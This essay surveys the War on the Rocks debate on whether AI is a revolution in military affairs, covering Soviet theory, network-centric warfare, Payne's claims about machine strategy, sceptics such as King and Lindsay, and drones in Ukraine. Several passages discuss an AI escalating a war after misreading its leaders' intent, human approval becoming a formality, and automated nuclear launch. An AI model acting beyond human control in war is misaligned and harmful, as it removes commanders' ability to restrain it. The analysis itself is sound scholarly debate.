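# Is AI a revolution in military affairs? The debate in War on the Rocks

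## What a revolution in military affairs is, and how War on the Rocks took up the question

A revolution in military affairs occurs when new technology, combined with new doctrine and organisation, makes older ways of fighting obsolete. Nuclear weapons and the mechanised armies of the Second World War are standard examples. Since at least 2019, contributors to the American online publication War on the Rocks have argued over whether artificial intelligence is another. Much of their vocabulary comes from an earlier argument about precision weapons and computer networks. Soviet officers began that argument in the 1970s, and the Pentagon took it up around the time of the 1991 Gulf War.

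War on the Rocks publishes articles and podcasts on strategy, defence and foreign affairs. It chooses its writers for their experience as serving or former officers, diplomats, intelligence professionals or scholars of war. According to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, the editors reject about 95 percent of submissions, require unsolicited commentaries to be between 800 and 2,500 words, and often ask a specialist to review a draft. They want a clear thesis near the top and a recommendation at the end. The essays are edited arguments by informed people, with links to evidence, but they are not peer-reviewed research, and the format favours confident claims. War on the Rocks also has commercial ties to the industry it covers, since its defence technology section, *Cogs of War*, is a partnership with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

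### From Soviet theory to the Pentagon

Soviet theorists began discussing a third twentieth-century revolution in military affairs in the mid-1970s, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence research institute in Washington. American work on joining sensors, computerised command and precision weapons into one network, which they called a reconnaissance-strike complex, alarmed them. In theory, it could find targets far behind the front and hit them accurately with non-nuclear weapons. Soviet plans for a war against NATO depended on superior numbers and on sending troops forward in successive waves. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, explains that the new weapons undercut both.

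Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, read the Soviet writings and asked an army officer, Andrew Krepinevich, to assess whether they were right. In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, Krepinevich (2002) reprints the July 1992 assessment and describes how it came about. In January 1991, just after the air campaign against Iraq began, the two men were discussing how they would recognise a new form of blitzkrieg. Marshall had noticed that such changes usually took military organisations by surprise.

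The assessment concluded that the Soviet theorists were right, and it set out a definition that the field still uses. A revolution occurs when four elements combine to fundamentally change how militaries conduct operations: new technologies, military systems that incorporate them, new operational concepts and adapted organisations.

Krepinevich held that the size of a change makes it revolutionary, not its speed, and that the change may take decades. The shift from the trenches of the First World War to the mobile warfare of the Second took a generation, and nuclear weapons and the doctrine for them took ten to fifteen years. This makes it hard to disprove a claim that a revolution is under way, because slow results do not count against it for a long time and an enthusiast can always reply that it is early.

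The Pentagon at first used the Soviet phrase "military-technical revolution". Krepinevich explains that it later switched to "revolution in military affairs" because some readers took the revolution to be mainly or wholly about technology. Marshall wrote in an August 1993 memorandum that the most important task for the next few years was to look for insights into "longer term changes in doctrine, concepts of operation, and organizational change". Lawrence is a military historian who heads the Dupuy Institute, which studies data on past combat. In *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (2025), he quotes Marshall's line and urges people to read the whole memorandum, though he says he has always believed in an evolution in military affairs instead.

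### Why the tank did not make the revolution

The usual illustration of Marshall's point is blitzkrieg, the fast mechanised offensive with which Germany overran France in 1940. Tanks had fought at Cambrai in 1917, and over the next two decades all the major powers improved their engines and aircraft and brought radio into military use. According to Krepinevich, Germany had the advantage because it was far more adept than France, Britain or the Soviet Union at operational and organisational innovation on land. The German army built its operations around speed and manoeuvre and, as CSET notes, separated its tank units from soldiers on foot, who would have slowed them down.

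But Germany exploited the new technology less thoroughly in strategic bombing, and was at a disadvantage in the Battle of Britain. The comparison therefore holds within one country as well as between countries, which makes German talent a less convincing explanation.

Other cases fit the formula less well. Krepinevich treats aircraft carriers as a revolution that the United States and Japan both grasped before the war, so that neither dominated the other as Germany had dominated on land. But CSET argues that although both navies had advanced carriers and aircraft, the American way of organising and using them gave a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons fit worst because the technology alone, as Krepinevich concedes, was radical enough to convince nearly all observers that a revolution had occurred. Historians have never agreed on which changes count as revolutions. The four elements work better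 as questions to ask about a new technology than as a test with a definite result.

The Gulf War made the idea famous. In *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, Wirtz (2025) recounts that precision weapons disabled Iraqi command and control, that satellite navigation let American armoured divisions cross an empty desert and surprise the Republican Guard, and that the ground fighting lasted about 100 hours. Krepinevich was more cautious at the time. He thought the war offered a glimpse of what was possible, as Cambrai had, and that if this was a revolution, it was at a stage comparable to the early 1920s. The United States had needed nearly six months to connect its systems well enough to realise a fraction of their potential, and the Iraqis had neglected many simple countermeasures.

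That caution was not widely shared as interest in the idea grew. By early 1994 the secretary of defense, William Perry, had set up a steering group under Marshall to coordinate all Pentagon work on the subject, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011). CSET observes that some practitioners outside Marshall's office came to regard precision strike as *the* revolution, when Marshall had meant it as one in a historical series. Some analysts also concluded that technology would remove much of the "fog and friction" of war.

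### Fog, friction and the network

The terms "fog" and "friction" come from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose nineteenth-century treatise *On War* is still the common reference for Western strategists. Fog is combatants' uncertainty about the enemy, their own side and the situation. Clausewitz compares action in war to movement in twilight, where things look "grotesque and larger than they really are" and a commander has to guess at the rest. Groh places this passage at the head of a chapter on the subject in *Network-Centric Warfare*. Friction is the sum of accidents, errors and fatigue that makes easy tasks hard. Dubaz (2016) quotes Clausewitz's best-known statement of it, that everything in war is simple but the simplest thing is difficult.

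Network-centric warfare was an American programme of the 1990s to link sensors, commanders and weapons. It was meant to give a decisive information advantage, because everyone on one side would share a single picture of the battle. In 1996 Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" that could identify, track and destroy targets across a whole theatre. In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out the navy's version in the *Proceedings* of the US Naval Institute. In his reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, the Marine colonel Hammes summarised their forecast that the network's owner would have total dominance and an overmatched enemy would have to submit. He noted that they supported this with studies of business firms. The concept nevertheless shaped doctrine and purchasing, and World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* lists the F-35 fighter and the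 army's Future Combat Systems among the equipment meant for it.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested the theory. According to *Winning and Losing the First Wired War* (2006), the invasion went more or less as promised even though most front-line troops were not on the network, because it was enough for commanders to be connected. Cebrowski, by then head of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, called the progress evident in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging" in his foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*.

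One battle in that invasion has become a stock example of the fog of war. On 2 April 2003 an American battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge near Baghdad, code-named Objective Peach. Marcone then received a report that a single Iraqi brigade was approaching. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Army Lite*, three came, with 5,000 to 10,000 troops and dozens of armoured vehicles. It was the largest Iraqi counterattack of the war, against about 1,000 American soldiers with 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," Marcone told MIT Technology Review, whose account notes that a conventional massed force is the easiest kind to detect. The battalion still won, but that is evidence for the value of American training and firepower more than for the value of the network.

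Friction hindered even the seemingly simple task of passing the information that the sensors did collect from a command post to soldiers a few miles ahead. *Winning and Losing the First Wired War* reported that more than three years into the war, local command centres were receiving vast amounts of information, while soldiers and marines on the ground were no better connected than in the previous war. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon, had found the same "digital divide" in the invasion itself.

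Critics went further and argued that the network would create its own confusion. *Net-War Questioned* (2003) quotes the Yale professor Charles Perrow, who found it easy to imagine "the fog of war being replaced by the fog of systems". Perrow worried that generals who could see everything would start to run small battles from afar. Armed Forces Journal's *The NCW Illusion* charges that enthusiasts had come to regard such interference as a virtue. Dubaz writes that users of effects-based operations, a related planning method that was supposed to paralyse the enemy with swift decisions, were themselves "paralyzed by an onslaught of mostly disordered information".

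In 2003 Perrow's phrase "fog of systems" was a conjecture. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes 2020), an essay by an air force pilot in War on the Rocks, treats it as the settled verdict on the whole programme and as a warning about AI. The verdict is open to dispute. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side in a well-known American war game, later called network-centric concepts "fundamentally flawed" for their reliance on systems analysis. A writer in Small Wars Journal answers that the fault lay in giving the technology to commanders and staffs who had no skill in analytical methods. If so, the Pentagon bought the equipment without making the organisational changes that were the other half of Marshall's formula.

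This is why both sides of the AI debate can argue from the same episode. Doubters can argue that more sensors and faster computers leave uncertainty in place and add new kinds. Those who expect more from AI can answer that the sensors collected plenty of information, but that the military lacked a way to sort it and get the useful part to the right person, which software may now be able to do. Krepinevich had identified that shortfall after the Gulf War. The record of 2003 cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody had such software then.

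### Nature and character

Cebrowski and Garstka, as Hammes read them, believed that the revolution had changed the fundamental nature of war. Most strategists would object to the word *nature*, which they use for what is true of all wars: organised violence for political ends, under uncertainty, between opposing wills. They use *character* for how people fight in a given period, including their weapons, methods, speed and organisation. War fought by mounted archers differs from war fought by drone operators only in character. Not everyone keeps to this distinction, and in his 1992 assessment Krepinevich repeatedly writes of a change in the "nature of warfare" when he plainly means the way militaries organise, equip and employ their forces.

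The strategist Colin Gray applied the distinction to the information revolution in 1996. War would remain, in Clausewitz's words, "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will", though its conduct might well change. Gray also doubted that any advantage would last, because opponents adapt and commercial technology spreads especially fast. Thirty years later, Wirtz finds that Gray's argument has held up well. The United States built its reconnaissance-strike complex, but the complex lost some of its appeal as costs rose, rivals copied it and precision strikes worked poorly against enemies motivated by religion or ideology. Yet Wirtz also sees the drones over Ukraine as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s, which would mean that the revolution was real but came late.

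The claim that AI changes the character of war is a moderate one. A large enough change in character would be a revolution in military affairs, even if the nature of war stayed the same. Saying that AI changes the nature of war goes further, since neither gunpowder nor the atomic bomb did that.

### The Commission's call for ideas

War on the Rocks was discussing the parallel before anyone in government asked it to. In a May 2019 podcast, *Net Assessment*, Marlowe, McGrath and Preble (2019) asked whether anything was different this time about the revolution in military affairs. The larger prompt came on 18 July 2019, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress had created to advise it and the executive branch, invited articles on five groups of questions, from data and hiring to international norms. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt,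 a former chief executive of Google, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their invitation, *In Search of Ideas*, Work and Schmidt (2019) complained that most talk about AI in war was "either too abstract or too narrowly technical".

Work and Schmidt's first and broadest question was how AI will affect "the character and/or the nature of war". They also asked whether AI differs from earlier technologies, and how the current story about it differs from the conversation about the revolution in military affairs after Desert Storm, the American campaign in the Gulf War. They promised that the commission's staff would read every article in the series and that at least two contributors would speak to the commissioners. They invited radical ideas, but they had already called AI one of the most important technologies for national security, and they also asked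 what might happen if the United States failed to develop it.

Many writers answered the call. RAND (2020) reported that ten essays by its researchers were accepted. Several contributors, including Hughes, took up the first question. The commission delivered its final report in 2021, and Schmidt and Work returned to War on the Rocks that May to discuss it in *Oh My, AI* (2021). Schmidt also addressed the question in a 2024 article with Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a passage Wirtz quotes, they wrote that AI "is rapidly changing the character of war" but that it is an illusion to think technology will change "the underlying human nature of conflict".

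CSET assessed AI against the four elements and reached a more sceptical conclusion. It found fast but uneven technical progress, some new military systems, little operational innovation, and no case in which the United States or China had changed its military organisations because of AI. The technical part of that assessment is dated, because it describes AI that was brittle outside its training environment and Pentagon programmes that were still new. But better models are not by themselves evidence that either military has reorganised.

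The question was still open on the site on 29 October 2026, when the podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?* (Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2026) took it up again. Ryan Evans, the founder of War on the Rocks, hosted Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and two think-tank researchers, Stacie Pettyjohn and Benjamin Jensen. The announced questions were what makes such a revolution revolutionary, whether one is happening now, whether it matters, and whether it is "just about drones and AI or something more". On a different programme, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz said that things are "increasingly different", that this does not mean everything has changed, and that he does not love the word "revolutionary".

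## The case that AI transforms war

The strongest claim that AI transforms war is about the minds that direct war more than the weapons. Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, made this claim in 2018 in the journal *Survival* and in a book, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne (2018) suggests that strategy has had only two revolutions. The first came some 100,000 years ago, when humans acquired language, self-reflection and the social life that made strategy possible. The second is happening now, as strategy moves beyond purely biological intelligence.

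War on the Rocks does not appear to have published an essay by Payne. Its readers could encounter his ideas through *Warbots* (Salisbury, 2021), a review of his later book, *I, Warbot*, and through essays that take the opposite view.

### An argument about minds

Payne's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Strategy is the use of violence as an instrument in uncertain circumstances, and human minds have always made it.
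2. Evolution, bodies and culture formed those minds, so emotion, prestige and fear of loss affect what people fight for and how hard.
3. Earlier technologies changed weapons and whole societies but left the decisions to human minds.
4. AI can make such decisions without a body, an evolved psychology or a culture.
5. Therefore AI may change something that no earlier military technology touched.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample to the claim that earlier technology left strategy intact. Bernard Brodie, a leading strategist of the period, reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued more fully that conventional defences mostly work by denial, or keeping the enemy from its objective, while nuclear weapons work by threatening punishment. With nuclear weapons, the losing side in a war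 could for the first time annihilate the winner.

Payne replies that punishment and denial both existed before 1945 and continued after it. More importantly, deterrence still depended on fear, misperception and guesses about an opponent's resolve. Some theorists of the 1950s and 1960s tried to replace all that with game theory, the mathematics of rational choice between opponents. But the records of the Cuban missile crisis show leaders feeling their way amid confusion and fear. Theorists could not take the emotion out of strategy. Payne argues that AI will make this possible, and he considers this the technology's "true radicalism".

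This is a stricter standard than Krepinevich's definition of a revolution in military affairs. Gunpowder, the tank and the atomic bomb all changed how militaries fight, but none clearly meets Payne's standard. A reader can therefore reject his claim and still believe AI is a revolution in the ordinary sense. The evidence for his claim is also thin. Shaffer (2019), reviewing *Strategy, Evolution, and War* for Joint Force Quarterly, calls the book "highly speculative" and notes that Payne is open about this.

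### Whether advice is enough

In places, Payne's claim is very modest. He concludes that non-biological intelligence may "shape" human strategy, which an AI could do just by giving advice. He describes an AI "oracle" that would test accepted wisdom, reject leaders' pet theories and find an enemy's weak points, without groupthink or excessive optimism.

But leaders have long had aids to thought. Salisbury begins her review with VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB developed after Soviet officials tried in 1979 to gain an advantage by outsourcing analysis. According to Shaffer, Payne himself believes that the invention of writing altered the psychological basis of strategy. AI that only gave advice would be the latest of these aids. To be unprecedented, it has to make decisions, and Payne's book is based on the premise that AI is a technology for making decisions as well as processing information.

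The dangers that worry Payne also come mainly from machines that act, since people can still reject advice from a machine that has misunderstood the goal. People often do not know what they want, or how badly, until the fighting has started. A machine could pursue what its leaders wanted at the outset, what they want now or what it predicts they will want later, and each might mean different targets. This is a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting a subordinate to do what a superior intends. Every army has that problem with its officers, but a machine acts faster and reasons less like its superiors.

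In a 2021 interview for the Carnegie Council, Payne said he expected humans to stay involved in strategic decisions for the rest of his life, probably in teams with machines. He thought AI struggled with questions such as what an enemy intends and how hard it will fight. Large language models were not yet in wide use, and Payne has since tested them in simulated crises, according to King's College London.

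In the interview, Payne was more concerned that delegation would spread upward from low-level tasks. First a machine flies the aircraft, and later an autonomous system links separate engagements and calls up the reserves. There has to be a "firebreak" somewhere above that where humans come in, but he said it was not clear where. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) gives a reason to expect delegation to spread this way. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the links between operators and their machines, and the essay predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose.

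That is plausible for a platoon under fire, but much less so for the decision to start a war, which leaders rarely have to make in seconds. Still, in *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) took the prospect seriously enough to introduce a special journal issue on it.

Nuclear threats are a special case because a state might automate them for reasons other than speed. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. An enemy may doubt that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, but has less reason to doubt that a machine would. Payne told the Carnegie Council about a related result from a RAND wargame about a crisis in East Asia. The players were told to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. Each side assumed that the other's machines were more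 ready to escalate, so it rushed to escalate first. As far as Payne knew, no computers took part, so the game is evidence about what people do when they believe the enemy has delegated decisions to machines.

Both the automated threat and the wargame work through human fear, which suggests that the nature of war survives a good deal of automation. Payne partly agrees. He told the interviewer that violence, passion and chance will remain, and that only the decision-making part of war's nature will change. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the usual definition of war's nature does not specify who makes the decisions, and someone using it would call the same development a change in war's character.

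AI would change the nature of war if machines kept fighting for goals that nobody on either side still held, because the violence would no longer serve a political end. Payne thinks a machine could escalate disastrously after misreading what its leaders want, but in 2018 he saw no imminent prospect of machines turning against people for motives of their own.

### AI as an enabling technology

*AI Will Change War, But Not in the Way You Think* (Clifford, 2019) makes a more moderate claim, which does not depend on machines acting as commanders. Clifford, a naval reserve officer and government consultant, wrote it in response to the Commission's call for ideas. He argues that war will always be violence applied to a political goal, and that AI will change only its character. In his view, AI is not itself a weapon but an enabling technology that, like electricity, improves many activities.

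His main example is a refuelling run. Software tracks a surveillance drone's fuel use and works out that it will need more. The system then uses AI-assisted intelligence to choose a safe route to the airbase for an unmanned refuelling vehicle. There a robot refuels the drone and reports that the job is done. All this happens without anyone firing a weapon or driving a fuel truck through dangerous country. But the chain works only if every part is up to date and can exchange data with the rest. A route planner with last month's intelligence, for example, could send the vehicle into an ambush.

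This is why Clifford sees procurement as the obstacle. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans in a single day that they were behind. Clifford expects no such moment with AI, which improves through continuous algorithm updates and software patches, so the advantage goes to whoever gets each improvement to the troops first. The Pentagon buys slowly. An advisory panel set up by Congress called some of its purchasing procedures obsolete, and a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion had stalled, although it was supposed to move fast. The Pentagon also had poor relations with the companies. Google had decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, after employees protested.

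Clifford compares the $54 billion that six technology companies spent on research in 2015 with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020. This exaggerates the gap, because the companies' figure covers research of every kind. A bigger weakness is that slow procurement is a reason the United States might get AI late, but is little evidence of how much AI will change war. Removing the driver from a refuelling run, for example, only automates an existing task. Clifford promises a "dramatic shift" in the character of war but does not describe a new way of fighting.

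Horowitz had already given a fuller account in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), published in the Texas National Security Review. He compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and says it can direct machines, interpret information and support command. Clifford's refuelling run involves all three. But Horowitz distinguishes a new technology from a military innovation, which he defines as a significant change in how a military organises itself and fights. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, a problem that faster procurement would not have fixed. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

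Horowitz argues that the spread of an innovation depends on its cost and how much it disrupts the organisation that adopts it. Disruption is hardest for leading militaries, which see little reason to change. In 2018 he judged that AI in war had not yet reached even the stage of the first tanks. Autonomous missions in Ukraine have since made that judgement out of date, but the distinction between having a technology and reorganising around it is still as useful.

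Horowitz and Payne also made different predictions. Payne expected a small lead in the quality of AI to be decisive in battle and hard for others to copy. He also expected AI to favour the attacker, partly because human defenders cling to what they hold and a machine would not share that bias. Horowitz thought that if civilian companies led the research, military uses might spread quickly and early leads would fade. He thought the opposite could happen if the important uses turned out to be purely military, or if computing became too expensive for most countries.

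His example of the machine gun shows the risk of generalising about attack and defence. The gun helped attackers when only they had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

### Drones and the deadlock of 1914

George Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, takes that stalemate as his model for the present. In 1914, European armies went to war with forces designed to move, and within months machine guns and heavy artillery had driven them into trenches. Dougherty sees a similar pattern in Ukraine, where drones and other robotic precision weapons find and destroy large vehicles near the front and break up infantry attacks. Some analysts blame the poor quality of the Russian troops, but he answers that in recent exercises Ukrainian drone units swiftly defeated front-line NATO armoured units too.

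Noorman (2026), in *March Separately, Strike Combined*, illustrates the change with two river crossings. At Sedan in May 1940, German engineers put a pontoon bridge over the Meuse, and some 600 tanks crossed. The Allies lost 167 aircraft attacking the bridge and never hit it. At Kherson in July 2022, Ukrainian rockets made three bridges over the Dnipro unusable for vehicles in ten days, and in November the Russians withdrew across the river. But the American-made launchers used at Kherson are precision weapons of the kind that worried Soviet theorists in the 1970s, so the episode provides little evidence about AI. This is compatible with Dougherty's argument, since an excerpt from his book *Beast in the Machine* describes the spread of precision to small, cheap weapons as only the first wave of a robotic revolution.

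American commanders plan to use massed drone strikes to clear a path for tanks. Dougherty argues that this repeats an error of the First World War, when all sides tried to break the deadlock with more firepower and made it worse. He believes a new kind of vehicle eventually restored movement. He proposes another new kind now, unmanned vehicles that fight like ground forces but fly just above the ground, in what soldiers call the air littoral.

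Dougherty (2019), in *Ground Combat Overmatch Through Control of the Atmospheric Littoral*, had worked out the details seven years earlier. Large drones with four or six rotors would fly about ten metres up, above the rubble and between the buildings, each with roughly the combat power of one or a few infantry soldiers. They would fight in formations he called arrays, fly over a block of houses to attack from above, and land to hold the ground they had taken. The drones would navigate on their own while one person directed the whole array. Dougherty kept a person in charge because he did not expect machines to understand a conflict or exercise good judgement, so his revolution does not depend on Payne's.

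Modern War Institute's *From Tactical Trench Killers to Strategic War Winners* draws a different lesson from the same history. It compares today's drones to the tanks that struggled through the mud at the Somme. On this view, drones have arrived, but armies have yet to learn how to use them on a large scale. Rivero (2026), in *The Illusion of the Drone Dome*, puts even less weight on equipment. He follows the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argues that troops can survive heavy fire and move through it if they use cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and small-unit manoeuvre. Rivero would combine these methods with jamming, deception, artillery and the army's own drones to blind the enemy at one place long enough to advance.

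Blitzkrieg gives some support to all of them, since it needed both the tank and an army organised to exploit it. Dougherty accepts part of this, since he asks for new units and tactics along with the new vehicles. He is also planning for the next decade and beyond, whereas Rivero thinks enemy drones are changing too quickly for the army to wait for better equipment.

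## Why skeptics expect the limits of data and the fog of war to persist

Dougherty's flying infantry would have to find their own way through a city full of civilians. In *AI At War*, King (2023) doubts that anyone can train a machine to do that reliably. King, a professor of war studies at the University of Warwick, wrote the essay for War on the Rocks as a review of *Four Battlegrounds*, defence analyst Paul Scharre's book about the competition between the United States and China over AI.

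### The argument from data

King starts from how machine learning works. A program processes huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal weights until it produces coherent answers. The resulting statistical model of past cases captures correlations but, King argues, not causes or intentions, so it fails when the world stops resembling the data. Such a system is poorly suited to fighting in a town, because soldiers and civilians are mixed together and the situation keeps changing. Companies and militaries had demonstrated drone swarms, but only in controlled conditions.

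Command is even harder to automate, because a commander has to interpret many kinds of information and balance political against military considerations. King points out that the managers of Google and Amazon, which have more data than almost anyone, do not expect an algorithm to take over their strategic decisions. But managers are not neutral on whether a machine could replace them.

King therefore expects AI to serve mainly as a new kind of military intelligence, sorting more information than any headquarters staff could read, while people continue to operate most of the weapons and "fog and friction will persist". He mainly doubts that robots will replace troops or that computers will replace generals. He still calls AI a "revolutionary way of seeing" the enemy, and he finds it plausible that superiority in data will be decisive between the United States and China. In King's reading,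 Scharre moved towards a similar view, from predicting autonomous killing machines in an earlier book to studying who has the data, computing power, talent and institutions.

His best example of useful military AI also qualifies his argument. Surveillance drones were producing more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon declassified some of the footage so that Project Maven could train image-recognition software on it. By July 2017 the software could detect 38 classes of object, and by the end of the year special operators were using it against the Islamic State. War had produced plenty of data for recognising vehicles on video, but it produces much less for predicting what the defenders of a town will do next.

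### Prediction and judgement

King draws on Goldfarb and Lindsay, who argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) that AI makes people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of a blurred object in a photograph. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter, and how much. In Lindsay's example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

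Machine learning makes prediction easier. When a product gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Easier prediction likewise raises the value of good data and clear judgement, which are both scarce in war.

The distinction exposes a weakness in King's case. It counts interpreting mixed information as prediction, so better machines could take over much of what King reserves for commanders. They could not settle whether bombing a bridge is worth the political damage, because people disagree about what the war is for.

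Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI does well in business because companies benefit from shared technical standards, enforceable agreements and stable expectations about what customers want. War breaks down many of those institutions. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war.

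| Condition that favours machine learning | What Lindsay says about war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Hundreds of factors interact |
| Large sets of digital data | Every war has unique features; exercises provide data for only some tactical tasks |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are vague, disputed and changeable |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense | Most command decisions need both |
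| No need for a detailed explanation | Commanders demand reasons, and courts martial may examine them |
| Tolerance for error | Often present, but not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues |
| Slow change in whatever the system learns | Both sides keep adapting |
| No need for dexterity or mobility | Fighting is physically demanding |

If AI speeds up war as enthusiasts expect, war will no longer meet the condition about slow change and will be harder for AI to learn. Lindsay still sees uses for military AI. He expects it to work best where military work resembles civilian office work, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, because standard procedures there produce orderly data.

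Lindsay also revives a warning from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that the programmers would have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and the navy had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter to make them. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas was writing about older software, but his objection applies to any system that has to work the first time against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

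Verbruggen (2020) sorted AI tasks by difficulty in *AI & Military Procurement*, for officials deciding what to buy. Image recognition and translation were the most promising because they are narrow and usually have a clear right answer. Detecting hate speech was harder because people disagree about what counts. Predicting social outcomes was hardest, and she cited research in which software predicted reoffending no better than people without expertise in criminal justice.

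Verbruggen worried most about products that appear to work but don't, since it is much easier to tell whether a tank works than whether a predictive program does. One civilian recruitment algorithm had treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse as signs of a good employee. Similar software in an army could reject good candidates, and soldiers assessed by software might learn to meet its criteria instead of doing their jobs well. She advised militaries to start from a specific problem, hire people who could judge a supplier's claims and pay for better ways of testing autonomous systems.

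### How AI could thicken the fog

King thinks commanders will see further but still face fog. Hughes argues that AI will probably make the fog worse, for four reasons.

One reason skeptics give is that militaries expect more of people who have better tools. As fighter aircraft became easier to fly, pilots had to manage radar, then missiles, then guided weapons and electronic attack. Bombers once needed nearly a dozen crew members and now need two. AI may help a soldier handle more information, but the military may respond by giving that soldier more to do.

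Another reason is that officers will have to deal with an unfamiliar kind of thinking. People guess at each other's intentions by imagining a mind like their own, whereas a neural network infers them from statistical patterns. An officer would need to consider how the enemy's machines might misread a move, and how friendly machines might misread the enemy's response.

Hughes's third reason is that hypersonic missiles leave so little time to respond that human approval may become a formality. People who only supervise a machine also tend to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Requiring a human to approve each attack is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

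The last reason is deception. AI makes disinformation easier to produce, and an enemy can also fool the AI. Researchers have used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car misread a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and paint to make an algorithm identify a toy turtle as a rifle. In war, similar tricks could hide a target or make a harmless object look like a target.

Hughes's main evidence for the second reason is a wargame that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). By his account, when a player withdrew forces to calm the crisis, the machines were likely to treat the withdrawal as a tactical advantage to pursue. When a player moved forces forward to show determination, the machines tended to treat the move as an imminent threat and to attack.

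This is weak evidence about AI if it is the game that Payne described, which was apparently played without computers, because the machines would then have behaved as people expected them to. RAND's summary lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the insights from the game. It lists as an implication that machines will "likely be worse" at reading de-escalation. In a later crisis game with language models, reported in War on the Rocks, the models chose ways out of the conflict until the organisers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

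### What better models have changed

King wrote that "even the tiniest change in the actual environment" makes machine learning useless. That is no longer true of AI in general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human testers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially on an updated set that includes much longer tasks.

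The clearest gains are in coding and mathematics, which are very different from street fighting. But no training set contains every obstacle in a long task, so a model that finishes the task must deal with many obstacles that were not in its training data. The same results make two earlier points out of date, the condition in Lindsay's table about long chains of reasoning and Verbruggen's remark that deep learning has trouble using prior knowledge.

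METR found less progress on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training a model by rewarding success is easy when a computer can check the answer, but harder when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as it often is in war. The gap may still close. These tests measure skill at assessing quality, which is different from choosing what a country should fight for.

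Other sceptical claims do not depend on how good the models are. Enemies will still hide, lie and adapt. The turtle trick may fail against newer software, but they will have good reason to look for another. Wars between major powers will still be too rare to supply many examples, and governments will still disagree internally about their aims. A better model can make better guesses from poor evidence, but it cannot reveal a well-hidden reserve force or decide for voters what a war is worth.

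### Drones in Ukraine and targets in Iran

King's prediction that swarms would not replace troops has held up so far. Lindsay, in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), notes that some drones in Ukraine use AI to acquire targets because jamming prevents remote control. But GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that today's drones cannot yet consistently carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control.

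King worried about a lack of training data, which better general-purpose models might partly overcome. GovAI, a research organisation, stresses the problem of jamming, which would remain. The most capable AI models would probably need outside computing power, reached through a link that the enemy can jam. Models small enough to run on the drone avoid that problem but can do less.

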